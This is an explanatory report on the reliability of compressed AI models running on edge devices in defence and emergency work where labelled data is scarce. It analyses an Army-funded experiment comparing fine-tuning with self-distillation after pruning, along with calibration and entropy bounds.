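# Reliability of compressed AI models on edge devices in defence and emergency work where labelled data is scarce

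## The setting and the basic concepts

Soldiers and emergency crews increasingly run AI models on edge devices, which are computers at the place of use, such as a drone's processor or a handheld unit. These devices have little power and memory and often no connection to a larger computer. To make a trained network (the original model) fit, engineers compress it into one that is smaller or needs less computation (the compressed model). They normally test the compressed model on examples whose correct answers, called labels, are known. On a battlefield or after an earthquake, there are few labels and few people to make them, and some developers then retrain the model on its own outputs. The result may be a model that is often wrong but highly confident, and that stays in use for a long time before anyone notices the errors.

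In a drone exercise on 19 May 2026, Florida State University had agencies in Florida and Missouri fly small drones over their own districts as if after a catastrophe. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the teams stitched their photographs into overhead maps and how a data manager then ran CLARKE, a classifier that sorts buildings and roads by damage. Although no disaster had happened, CLARKE marked 35.3% of the 50.5 km of road as damaged, while people looking at the same images put the figure at about 5%. In one small area it labelled nearly 80% of the road "total damage". The likely causes were that road lines on the public map did not match the roads in the photographs, the classifier misread shadows and dark tar, and trees hid the road surface.

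Everyone could see that something was off, because nothing had hit the roads. After a real hurricane, 35% might have looked plausible.

CLARKE did better on buildings, with a micro F1 score of 0.834. When each building gets exactly one label, micro F1 is the share of buildings labelled correctly. But only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so marking every building as undamaged would have scored around 0.90. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say that an exercise without real damage could not test the full damage scale.

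### Why the models must be small

The first constraint is bandwidth. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, report that drone teams at recent disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of imagery a day. At an illustrative speed of 10 megabits per second, which is generous where masts are down, the smaller amount takes more than ten hours to send and the larger about three and a half days. At Hurricane Ian in 2022, the data overwhelmed the cellular and satellite links, so people carried hard drives to the emergency centres. After CLARKE was used at Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, *Challenges and Research Directions* (2025) advised future teams to take graphics processors into the field with the drones.

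In war, opponents deliberately break communication links. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes jamming that blocks GPS and cuts the radio connection between drone and pilot. It also describes a workaround now common in Ukraine, drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The alternative is for the drone to make decisions on board. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has likely done this with the V2U, a drone in which Ukrainian analysts found no parts for operator control. Military writers use the term "tactical edge" for this setting, in which edge devices operate near the fighting and links to distant servers may be jammed or absent.

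A model that runs on the device itself is limited by the device's power and memory. CLARKE took an average of 209 seconds to process a map on a desktop computer with a graphics card that can draw about 450 watts. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano 2, a module for robots and drones, has 8 gigabytes of memory and a 15-watt mode, according to SiliconANGLE. A language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers, mostly weights, that are set during training) needs 14 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so it does not fit. At 8 bits it needs 7 gigabytes, which leaves one for the operating system, the camera feed and the intermediate results. At 4 bits it needs 3.5 gigabytes and fits comfortably.

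The size of the weights also limits how fast the model can respond, because a model of this type has to read all its weights from memory for each word fragment it produces. Electronic Design's *Mini SOM Brings LLMs to Robots and Drones* gives the module's memory speed as up to 120 gigabytes per second. The 8-bit version can therefore produce at most about 17 fragments a second and the 4-bit version about 34, while a drone closing on a moving vehicle may have less than a second to respond.

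*Onboard AI* (Miller and Lohn, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a somewhat dated example of how much accuracy a smaller model can lose. It compares the largest and smallest members of YOLOv7, a family of models that find objects in images. The smallest was 25 times smaller and needed 60 times fewer calculations, so it could run on a small drone. It reached 38.7% mean average precision, a standard score for detection, against about 57% for the largest. Steckler gives a similar figure for 2026, with the best detectors for edge devices performing roughly 30% worse than their laboratory variants. Both comparisons set a small design against a large one, so neither isolates the effect of compressing a given model. The loss is also not inevitable, as Miller and Lohn found that Google's translation models for phones came close to its cloud versions.

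The most current account of these limits is *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It explains that a drone can either use remote computing power over a link that an enemy can jam, or carry a smaller model with narrower abilities. Small models respond fast enough but cannot handle many complex battlefield decisions, while more capable large models are too slow for many drone tasks. GovAI expects it to take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best fit on board most drones. That forecast covers only memory and hardware, not whether such models would be reliable once on board.

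### Why labels are scarce

Labelling this kind of image takes trained people. For CLARKE's training data, 130 annotators labelled 21,716 buildings on a five-class damage scale, and reviewers then checked the labels in two stages. The images came from ten disasters. Manzini and colleagues trained eight models on six of these and tested them on the other four, because responders always need the model for a disaster that is not in the training set. The best model scored a macro F1 of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each damage class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. This makes it a much stricter measure than the micro F1 from the exercise, and probably a more useful one for responders looking for destroyed houses.

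A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. For example, CLARKE's training images contained no mountains, and it did poorly in Pennsylvania when the remnants of Hurricane Debby arrived there. Large labelling efforts do not remove this problem, because the labels always describe earlier disasters.

Military data are even scarcer. Armed forces keep much of their imagery secret, so they can't use the cheap outside labelling that civilian developers buy. Public pictures of the relevant vehicles are also rare, and one of the military datasets in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) consists of 289 hand-labelled image crops. Researchers therefore make do with civilian data. To evaluate models trained on civilian images, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged cars,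 buses, trucks and tanks into one class called "vehicle". This removed the distinction between tanks and other vehicles, which is the one a soldier would most want. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), measured radar data are considerably more expensive to acquire than optical images, and simulated data often differ too much from measured data to be used directly.

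Armed forces may also have data but lack labels for it. Steckler recounts that in 2024 the manager of an Army programme meant to deliver trusted AI admitted that the service's data was scattered and unlabelled. Opponents also work to make old labels useless. Russian and Ukrainian forces both use inflatable and plywood decoys, smokescreens and cloaks that mask heat. A correct label made last spring may therefore be of little use in training a model to recognise a tank this autumn.

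### Three ways to shrink a model

*On Accelerating Edge AI* (Sander, Dasari and colleagues, 2025), a survey with an author from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes the three main compression methods. All three work because trained networks usually have more parameters than they need. The survey also notes that compression comes without performance guarantees, so somebody has to test each compressed model.

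**Pruning** removes parts of a trained network. Suppose a layer has three neurons, each of which multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results:

| Neuron | Original weights | After removing single weights | After removing a whole neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, −0.1 | 0.9, 0 | 0.9, −0.1 |
| B | 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| C | −0.3, 0.1 | −0.3, 0 | removed |

When both inputs are 1, the original neurons output 0.8, 1.0 and −0.2. Setting the three smallest weights to zero changes these outputs slightly, to 0.9, 0.8 and −0.3, and keeps half the weights, a retention of 50%. Deleting neuron C instead leaves the outputs of A and B unchanged, but the next layer no longer receives C's output. This keeps four of the layer's six weights, a retention of 67%.

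Removing single weights usually lets engineers discard more of the network than removing whole neurons does. But it saves time only with special chips or software, because an ordinary processor still multiplies by the zeros in the middle column. Removing whole neurons makes the layer smaller on any device.

**Quantization** stores or computes a network's numbers with fewer bits. Four bits allow 16 values, and a common scheme uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7, and a scale factor. For the weights 0.82, −0.31, 0.07 and −1.40, the largest in size is 1.40, so the scale is 1.40 ÷ 7 = 0.2. Dividing by the scale gives 4.1, −1.55, 0.35 and −7, which round to 4, −2, 0 and −7. Multiplying by the scale then gives 0.80, −0.40, 0 and −1.40. With every input equal to 1, the neuron's output changes from −0.82 to −1.00.

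If an outlier of 7.0 replaces −1.40, the scale becomes 1 and the other three weights round to 1, 0 and 0, which destroys most of the information they carried. Much of the research on quantization concerns such outliers, both in the weights and in the signals that pass between layers. Engineers choose settings for those signals by running sample inputs through the network. These samples are called a quantization calibration set, which has nothing to do with calibrated confidence (see below).

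Real networks differ greatly in how well they tolerate quantization. In figures that Sander and colleagues reproduce, quantization after training shrank the image classifier Inception v3 from 95.7 to 23.9 megabytes and lowered its accuracy only from 78.0% to 77.2%. MobileNet v2, a network designed for phones, shrank from 14 to 3.6 megabytes, but its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 63.7% and it ran slightly slower, taking 98 milliseconds instead of 89. When engineers included the rounding in training, MobileNet v2 kept an accuracy of 70.9% and ran in 54 milliseconds. The figures cover only four networks, but the two compact ones lost the most accuracy from quantization after training, and compact networks are the ones people want on edge devices. Including the rounding in training requires further training, which usually means labelled data.

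**Distillation** trains a small student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger teacher model. For example, the teacher might assign a photograph probabilities of 0.70 for "tank", 0.25 for "self-propelled gun" and 0.05 for "truck". The student can learn more from these probabilities than from the human label "tank", because they also indicate that this tank looks somewhat like a self-propelled gun and very little like a truck. No person has to label the photograph, which is much of the method's appeal where labels are scarce.

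### Training on a model's own outputs

In ordinary distillation, the teacher is a different, larger model, while in self-distillation, developers prune a network and train what is left to match the original. Self-distillation is one form of self-labelling, which here means training on a model's own outputs. Another form uses pseudo-labels, where developers treat the model's top answer as the true label and discard the other probabilities.

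Training a model on pseudo-labels affects its confidence differently from training it on its own full probabilities. With the usual training method, each step moves the model's raw score for an answer in proportion to the gap between the target and the current probability. Suppose a model gives 0.55 to "tank", 0.40 to "gun" and 0.05 to "truck". The pseudo-label turns this into a target of 1, 0 and 0. The gaps are +0.45, −0.40 and −0.05, so every training pass pushes the score for "tank" up and the others down. Confidence in "tank" climbs towards 100% whether or not the vehicle is a tank. If the target were the model's own full probabilities, the gaps would all be zero and the scores would not change.

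Self-distillation lies between these. A pruned student that now gives 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10 for the same photograph has gaps of +0.15, −0.10 and −0.05 to its teacher, the original model. Training moves the student back towards the original's answer and uncertainty, but also towards its mistakes, because nobody who knows what the vehicle was takes part in the process. An Army-funded experiment examined self-labelling after pruning on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

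### Confidence, entropy and calibration

Confidence is the probability a model gives to its chosen answer, which is 0.55 in the example above. Entropy measures how spread out all the probabilities are, and its formula is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.57 bits, and three equal probabilities have 1.58 bits, the maximum for three answers. Entropy can differ between predictions with the same confidence. Probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 have an entropy of 1.22 bits because the model has in effect narrowed the choice to two answers, while 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 have an entropy of 1.44 bits.

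A device can compute both numbers in flight without labels, but neither is evidence that the answer is right. That requires calibration, which means that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, a doctoral thesis at King's College London, Huang (2026) observes that standard neural networks are typically overconfident. The thesis also uses a large teacher and a small student to illustrate that distillation does not necessarily pass on the teacher's calibration.

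The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers sort predictions into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$ and $N$ the total. Imagine an original and a compressed model that each classify the same 20 vehicles:

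| Model | Higher-confidence group | Lower-confidence group | Total right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 answers at 90%, 9 right | 10 answers at 50%, 5 right | 14 of 20 | 0 |
| Compressed | 16 answers at 95%, 12 right | 4 answers at 70%, 2 right | 14 of 20 | 0.20 |

Both models are right 70% of the time. The original model's accuracy equals its confidence in each group, so its ECE is 0. The compressed model's accuracy is 75% in the first group and 50% in the second, and differs from its confidence by 0.20 in both. Its ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.20, where 0.8 and 0.2 are the groups' shares of the predictions.

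Suppose a crew acts on any answer with at least 90% confidence and sends the rest to an analyst. With the original model, the crew acts on ten answers, one of which is wrong. With the compressed model, the crew acts on sixteen, four of which are wrong, and the analyst sees only two of the model's six errors. A test of accuracy alone would miss this difference because the two models are equally accurate.

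ECE has its own weaknesses. A model that gave every answer 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. ECE also ignores the direction of the error, so an underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one. It is noisy in small samples. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers at 90% confidence gets exactly nine right only about 39% of the time, so with twenty vehicles even a perfectly calibrated model will usually show an error above zero. Calculating ECE also requires labels, which are scarce in this work.

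### Silent overconfidence

Silent overconfidence means that a model's confidence is higher than its accuracy over the inputs the system meets in a stated use, and that nothing in the system's normal operation (no label, alarm, cross-check or human review) reveals the gap. The term describes a pattern over many answers, so a single wrong answer at 95% confidence does not qualify. A calibrated model also gets about one in twenty such answers wrong.

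Low accuracy is a different problem from overconfidence. A model that is right 55% of the time at 55% confidence is weak, but a crew that knows this can send its answers to an analyst or choose not to use it. A model that is right 90% of the time is still overconfident if its confidence is 99% on nearly every answer.

A detected failure is a separate case. CLARKE's road results were badly wrong, but people caught the errors. Whether the results were also overconfident is unknown, because Manzini and colleagues report no confidence figures for them. The second condition depends on the people and procedures around a model as much as on the model itself. In CLARKE's workflow, a data manager inspects the results before emergency managers receive them. Without that person, or with the model on a drone that has no link, the same errors could go unnoticed. Users may not look for them either. When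 Manzini and colleagues trained 91 disaster practitioners on the system, the group asked only one question about how well the model performed. They were otherwise interested in whether the outputs would fit existing workflows.

### What different tests can show

An ideal test would run the compressed model on its actual device, where and when it is used, with a correct label for every input. Nobody can run such a test, and every available kind of evidence fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

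Controlled experiments change one thing at a time, such as the amount of pruning, so they can show what caused a loss of performance. They mostly use public data that are very different from battlefield data. Comparing a compressed model with its original, item by item, shows which answers changed and needs no labels, but both models can give the same wrong answer. Checking whether a model's confidence is justified does need labels, and the results hold only for data like those in the test. Testers can also vary the conditions deliberately, with fog, blur or a new region, but this covers only the changes they thought of, and an adversary designing a decoy will look for others.

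Trials on real devices reveal delays and faults that do not appear on a desktop computer. Field reports come from the right conditions, but usually nobody has recorded the correct answers. Exercises fall between the two, and Manzini and colleagues call them good operational tests but find their value for judging a learning model less clear. Statistical theory can provide a guarantee from a few labels if the labelled cases resemble future ones, an assumption that a changing enemy or an unfamiliar disaster is most likely to break. Official rules and safety standards specify which of these kinds of evidence an organisation should gather and who must sign for the result, but a model can formally meet them with test data that no longer match its use.

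## The Army-funded experiment on self-labelling after pruning

In *Constrained Edge AI Deployment*, Sander, Moe and colleagues (May 2025) pruned a language model in steps and retrained it after each step, using the correct answers in one series of runs and the unpruned model's outputs in the other. The researchers had in mind units with poor connections and few labels. They concluded that letting a model label its own data is a "compelling and practical alternative" to ordinary training on labels. The US Army Research Laboratory funded the work, and one of the six authors works there.

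The model was OLMo2-7B-SFT, an open language model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. CommonsenseQA has 12,102 questions with five answer options each, so random guessing gets about 20% right. Of these, 9,741 were for training, 1,221 for validation and 1,140 for the final test. Each prompt began with two solved examples.

### Pruning and the two losses

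A language model of this type alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different words, and MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. Sander and colleagues pruned only the MLP layers, which hold most of the parameters. Each neuron in these layers has a row of weights in two matrices, GATE and UP, and a column in a third, DOWN. They scored each neuron by the average L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of its two rows. For example, a neuron with GATE weights of 0.3 and 0.4 and UP weights of 0.6 and 0.8 has norms of 0.5 and 1.0, so its score is 0.75. This rule needs no data, but a neuron with small weights can still matter for a particular task.

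The self-distillation runs went as follows:

1. Run the unpruned model on every training question and store its raw output scores.
2. Convert the model from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.
3. Remove a fixed percentage of the neurons in each block, starting with the lowest scores.
4. Train the remaining network on the questions, so that its outputs move towards the stored ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model is small enough.

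The fine-tuning runs skipped the first step and used the correct answers in the fourth. Their loss, the quantity that training reduces, was the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\sum_i y(i)\,\log p_S(i)$$

Here $p_S(i)$ is the pruned model's probability for answer $i$, and $y(i)$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The loss is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, and it is zero only when that probability is 1.

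Self-distillation used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = T^2 \sum_i p_T(i)\,\bigl[\log p_T(i) - \log p_S(i)\bigr]$$

The teacher's probabilities are $p_T(i)$. The temperature $T$ divides both models' raw scores before they become probabilities, so a value above 1 gives unlikely answers more influence. Sander and colleagues do not report the temperature they used.

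Suppose the correct answer is B. The teacher gives the five options probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the pruned student gives them 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, so both wrongly choose A. The cross-entropy, using natural logarithms, is −log 0.30, or 1.20, and training on it pushes the student strongly towards B. The KL divergence with $T$ at 1 is only 0.04, because the student already nearly matches the teacher, and training on it pushes the student slightly further towards A.

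### Accuracy

With all the training questions, the results were:

| Retention | Training accuracy, fine-tuned | Training accuracy, distilled | Test accuracy, fine-tuned | Test accuracy, distilled | Entropy, fine-tuned | Entropy, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (unpruned) | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.747 | 0.747 | 0.537 | 0.537 |
| 91% | 0.981 | 0.721 | 0.705 | 0.697 | 0.366 | 0.638 |
| 81% | 0.990 | 0.719 | 0.639 | 0.637 | 0.354 | 0.689 |
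| 70% | 0.987 | 0.717 | 0.579 | 0.598 | 0.423 | 0.680 |
| 61% | 0.967 | 0.705 | 0.481 | 0.520 | 0.592 | 0.708 |
| 50% | 0.898 | 0.657 | 0.365 | 0.390 | 1.005 | 0.874 |

The two methods are about equally accurate down to 81% retention, and below that distillation is 2 to 4 points more accurate. With either method, the model loses about 11 points of accuracy at 81% retention and about half its original accuracy at 50%.

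At 81% retention, the fine-tuned model got 99% of its training questions right but only 64% of the test questions, so it had largely memorised the training set. The distilled model got 71.9% of the training questions right, almost the same as the teacher's 71.7%.

Sander and colleagues repeated everything with smaller shares of the training data. Each cell below gives the test accuracy of the fine-tuned model and then of the distilled one:

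| Retention | 25% of the data | 50% of the data | 75% of the data | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 0.632 / 0.646 | 0.665 / 0.654 | 0.688 / 0.683 | 0.705 / 0.697 |
| 81% | 0.544 / 0.561 | 0.593 / 0.594 | 0.606 / 0.615 | 0.639 / 0.637 |
| 70% | 0.426 / 0.464 | 0.497 / 0.529 | 0.540 / 0.559 | 0.579 / 0.598 |
| 61% | 0.327 / 0.380 | 0.414 / 0.464 | 0.452 / 0.486 | 0.481 / 0.520 |
| 50% | 0.234 / 0.267 | 0.287 / 0.342 | 0.340 / 0.376 | 0.365 / 0.390 |

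Distillation outperforms fine-tuning in 16 of the 20 comparisons, including all 12 at 70% retention or less. Fine-tuning is never ahead by more than 1.1 points. At 50% retention, Sander and colleagues report an advantage of 3–5% for distillation, while their tables show 2.5 to 5.5 points, with the smallest gain when all the data were available.

Many of these gaps are close to sampling error. With 1,140 test questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the two models' errors are independent, the difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and only three of the 20 gaps are more than twice their standard error. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions, but Sander and colleagues do not report how many questions only one model got right, which is needed to calculate it. They also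 report only one run for each setting. A small advantage for distillation under heavy pruning still seems likely because the direction is so consistent, though the 12 wins are not independent, since the smaller models in each series are derived from the larger ones.

The tables have no row for a pruned model without retraining, so they do not show how much accuracy either method restored. Sander and colleagues also expected distillation to keep weights at more meaningful sizes, which would make the pruning rule choose better neurons. The accuracies cannot isolate this effect, because the two series differ both in how the model was trained and in which neurons it lost after the first cut. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) later tested a related idea in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*. They found no benefit from choosing what to prune with the same loss used for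 recovery, which gives Sander and colleagues' idea little support.

### Entropy

Under mild pruning, the distilled model has much higher entropy than the fine-tuned model. At 81% retention, the distilled model's entropy is 0.689 and the fine-tuned model's is 0.354, although their accuracy is nearly equal. By 50% retention, the fine-tuned model has the higher entropy, at 1.005 compared with 0.874. This reversal also occurs with less data, and with only a quarter of the questions it comes earlier, at 70% retention.

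Sander and colleagues interpret the fine-tuned models' low entropy as a sign that they will be overconfident, which would cause systems that use confidence to flag doubtful answers to miss more errors. They see the distilled models' steadier entropy as an advantage. But between 91% and 61% retention, the distilled model's accuracy fell from 0.697 to 0.520 while its entropy rose only from 0.638 to 0.708, so a crew monitoring average entropy on a device would have seen little sign of the decline. The entropy of individual answers might still distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the averages cannot show whether it does.

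A proof by Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, explains much of the pattern. When training with this KL loss has converged, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus the remaining divergence between them, so it cannot be lower than the teacher's. For cross-entropy training, the same result implies that the model's entropy equals its training loss, which can fall to zero. Zucchet and Linderman confirmed this second relation on OLMo 2, the model family that the Army-funded experiment used.

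A lightly pruned network can memorise the labels, so its loss and entropy both fall well below the teacher's. Heavier pruning removes that capacity, and entropy rises. All 20 distilled models have entropy above the teacher's 0.537, as the theory predicts. However, the proof covers only the training data and assumes that training has converged, which Sander and colleagues do not show. It does not establish whether the confidence is justified on new questions.

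### What the entropy implies about confidence

Sander and colleagues report no expected calibration error and no average confidence. A bound from information theory recovers part of the missing information. In the form that *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) attributes to Hellman and Raviv, among others, the error probability of the best guess is at most half the entropy in bits. Applied to a model's own probabilities, the "error probability" is 1 minus the confidence, so

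$$\text{mean confidence} \;\ge\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean entropy in bits}$$

The proof is short. Let $m$ be the confidence in one answer.

- If $m$ is at least one half, merge all the other options into one. Merging cannot raise the entropy, so the original entropy is at least that of a two-way choice with probabilities $m$ and $1-m$. That curve lies on or above the straight line $2(1-m)$ in this range.
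- If $m$ is below one half, every option has a probability of at most $m$, so the entropy is at least $-\log_2 m$, which is also greater than $2(1-m)$.

Averaging over all the questions preserves the inequality.

Sander and colleagues do not state whether their entropy is in bits (base-2 logarithms) or nats (natural logarithms). Assuming nats is more cautious because it leads to a weaker conclusion. One nat is 1.443 bits, so the fine-tuned model's entropy of 0.354 nats at 81% retention is 0.511 bits. Its mean confidence was therefore at least 1 − 0.255, or about 0.745, while its accuracy was 0.639. If the entropy comes from the test questions, the model was overconfident by at least 10 points on average.

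For the distilled model, 0.689 nats is 0.994 bits, so the bound gives a mean confidence of at least 0.503. That is below its accuracy of 0.637, so the bound does not show whether the model was overconfident. Fano's inequality, derived in *Quantum information theory*, gives an upper limit. With five options, mean confidence was at most about 0.83 for the distilled model and about 0.93 for the fine-tuned model. The distilled model could therefore have been underconfident, well calibrated on average or overconfident by up to 19 points.

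The lowest possible mean confidence under each reading of the unit is:

| Retention | Fine-tuned: accuracy | Minimum confidence if nats | Minimum confidence if bits | Distilled: accuracy | Minimum confidence if nats | Minimum confidence if bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 0.705 | 0.736 | 0.817 | 0.697 | 0.540 | 0.681 |
| 81% | 0.639 | 0.745 | 0.823 | 0.637 | 0.503 | 0.656 |
| 70% | 0.579 | 0.695 | 0.789 | 0.598 | 0.509 | 0.660 |
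| 61% | 0.481 | 0.573 | 0.704 | 0.520 | 0.489 | 0.646 |
| 50% | 0.365 | 0.275 | 0.498 | 0.390 | 0.370 | 0.563 |

If the unit is bits, the distilled models were overconfident too, by at least 12 points at 61% retention and at least 17 at 50%. That would badly weaken the case for distillation as the safer method. The bound also becomes loose when a model spreads its probability widely, as *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound* points out for large numbers of options. For five equal probabilities, it gives a minimum confidence below zero, although the true value is 0.20. The low minimum for the fine-tuned model at 50% retention therefore doesn't show that the model is well calibrated.

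The tables give an entropy of 1.802 for the fine-tuned model at 50% retention with a quarter of the data, but five options allow at most 1.609 nats, or 2.322 bits. Either the unit is bits, or the calculation covered more than the five answers, perhaps the model's whole vocabulary. The second explanation is quite possible because PyTorch, the software library used in the experiment, uses natural logarithms by default. Salim and colleagues found that the ability to follow instructions collapses before knowledge does, so a heavily pruned model might stop answering in the expected form and put probability on words that are not among the options. If the calculation included those words, the minimum confidence would still hold for the model's most likely word, but the maximum from Fano's inequality would not.

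It is also unclear whether the entropy was measured on training or test questions. Sander and colleagues write that they evaluated the models on a held-out test set with five metrics, but one of the five is accuracy on the training set. If the entropy came from training questions, the confidence of 0.745 would have to be compared with an accuracy of 0.990, and there would be no evidence of overconfidence. Test questions seem more likely, because a model that has memorised 99% of its training answers would normally be almost certain of them, and its entropy on those questions would probably be well below 0.354.

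### Other comparisons of labels and teacher outputs

Several groups have compared distillation with conventional training after pruning, with mixed results. The strongest support for distillation comes from Nvidia's Minitron models. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) cut a model from 15 billion parameters to 4 billion and retrained it both ways with equal computing power. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, distillation reached 37.8% and conventional training 24.6%, which is about what guessing gives. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, the two were nearly equal, at 51.0% and 50.9%. The "labels" were the next words of ordinary text, so the result supports using the teacher's probabilities as a training signal but has little bearing on reducing the work of human annotators.

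Later developers adopted the recipe. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a compressed Polish model trained with the KL loss alone. One reason it gives is that the teacher's full probabilities carry confidence calibration that training on hard labels would lose. The entropy figures at 81% retention are consistent with this idea, but they do not measure calibration.

The result was different for models that process images as well as text, which are closer to what a drone needs. Huang, Thede and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models*, pruned three such models and found that distillation without labels matched training on labels when they removed 15% of the language component. At higher ratios it did significantly worse, the reverse of what Sander and colleagues saw. Huang and colleagues argue that a heavily pruned model needs correct answers to realign its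 outputs. Labels may also have helped more because two of their training sets have between 650,000 and 700,000 examples, which a model can't memorise as easily as 9,741 questions. The best method in their tests combined training on labels with matching the teacher's internal signals.

CommonsenseQA also only requires a model to choose one of five answers. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B and retrained it on answers written by the unpruned model. The pruned model kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required it to write out a solution. Even when they trained it on the same type of school mathematics problems as in the test, it scored 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. A pruned model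 that still picks reasonable answers from a list may therefore fail when a crew asks it to work out a fuel requirement or write a report.

In the version of *Constrained Edge AI Deployment* (2025) published that October in the proceedings of MILCOM, a military communications conference, the abstract described distillation's accuracy as "comparable or superior". In the Army-funded group's January 2026 follow-up, *Advancing Model Refinement*, Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a mixture of both losses, using a much larger model as the teacher. An automatic search chose the weight of each loss, and in 14 of the 16 listed results it gave the cross-entropy loss no weight.

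They later withdrew that finding because of an error in their code. A language model predicts the next word fragment at each position in a text, so the loss has to compare each prediction with the fragment that follows. Their code did not shift the targets by one position, so the cross-entropy loss compared the predictions with the wrong fragments. In a correction notice, they tell readers not to rely on the result and announce a corrected study. They do not mention the 2025 experiment in the notice. The same error probably did not affect it, because its fine-tuned models learned up to 99% of the training answers, which would be very unlikely with the wrong targets.

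### Is self-labelling a practical alternative?

The best argument for the claim, which Sander and colleagues do not make, is that a unit in the field usually has many inputs and few labels. They compare the two methods on equal numbers of questions. If a unit can label only a quarter of the 9,741 questions, fine-tuning on that quarter at 70% retention gives an accuracy of 0.426, while distillation on all the questions gives 0.598 without any labels. The difference of 17 points is far beyond sampling error. A unit could also train on the few labels it has and distil on the rest, but the experiment did not include this.

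The setting was otherwise favourable, however. The training and test questions came from the same collection, whereas the data a unit collects before a mission may well differ from what it meets during it. Teachers also become less useful on unfamiliar material. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) found that an original model gave poor guidance on a dataset other than the one it had learned from, until they trained it further on about 100 billion word fragments, which a field unit could not do.

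The teacher was also wrong on 28% of the training questions, even in this familiar setting. Its error rate could be much higher on military or disaster images, which are rare in the training data of general-purpose models, and the student would copy those errors too.

Self-labelling removed the need for labels in training but not in testing. Sander and colleagues could measure the distilled model's fall to 0.520 only because they had 1,140 questions with correct answers. A unit with no labels could have checked only the entropy, which barely changed. On this evidence, a more realistic plan is to use the few available labels for testing and the model's own outputs for training.

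The pruning also lost too much accuracy for practical use, as Sander and colleagues acknowledge. They pruned only the MLP layers, so at 50% retention only about 10% of the original MLP neurons were left. By comparison, they say Minitron reaches about 50% retention with an accuracy loss of 2–4%. In their own Minitron results, Sreenivas and colleagues report somewhat larger losses on several tests for the better of their two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which kept 4.5 billion parameters. MMLU fell from 65.3% to 60.5%, HellaSwag from 81.8% to 76.1% and school mathematics from 48.6% to 41.2%. These losses are still much smaller than the fall from 74.7% to 39.0% in the Army-funded experiment. But the retraining used 94 billion word fragments and 32 of Nvidia's DGX H100 server nodes, and it remains unknown whether distillation would keep its advantage over labels if a field unit combined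 better pruning with little data.

All the runs used eight A40 cards, which are made for servers, so the experiment did not test the models on edge devices. Even on the server cards, the speed gains were modest. At 91% retention, the pruned models took about 2.98 seconds for a forward pass, slower than the unpruned model's 2.79 seconds. At 50% retention, they needed less than half the unpruned model's calculations but still took 62% to 66% as long.

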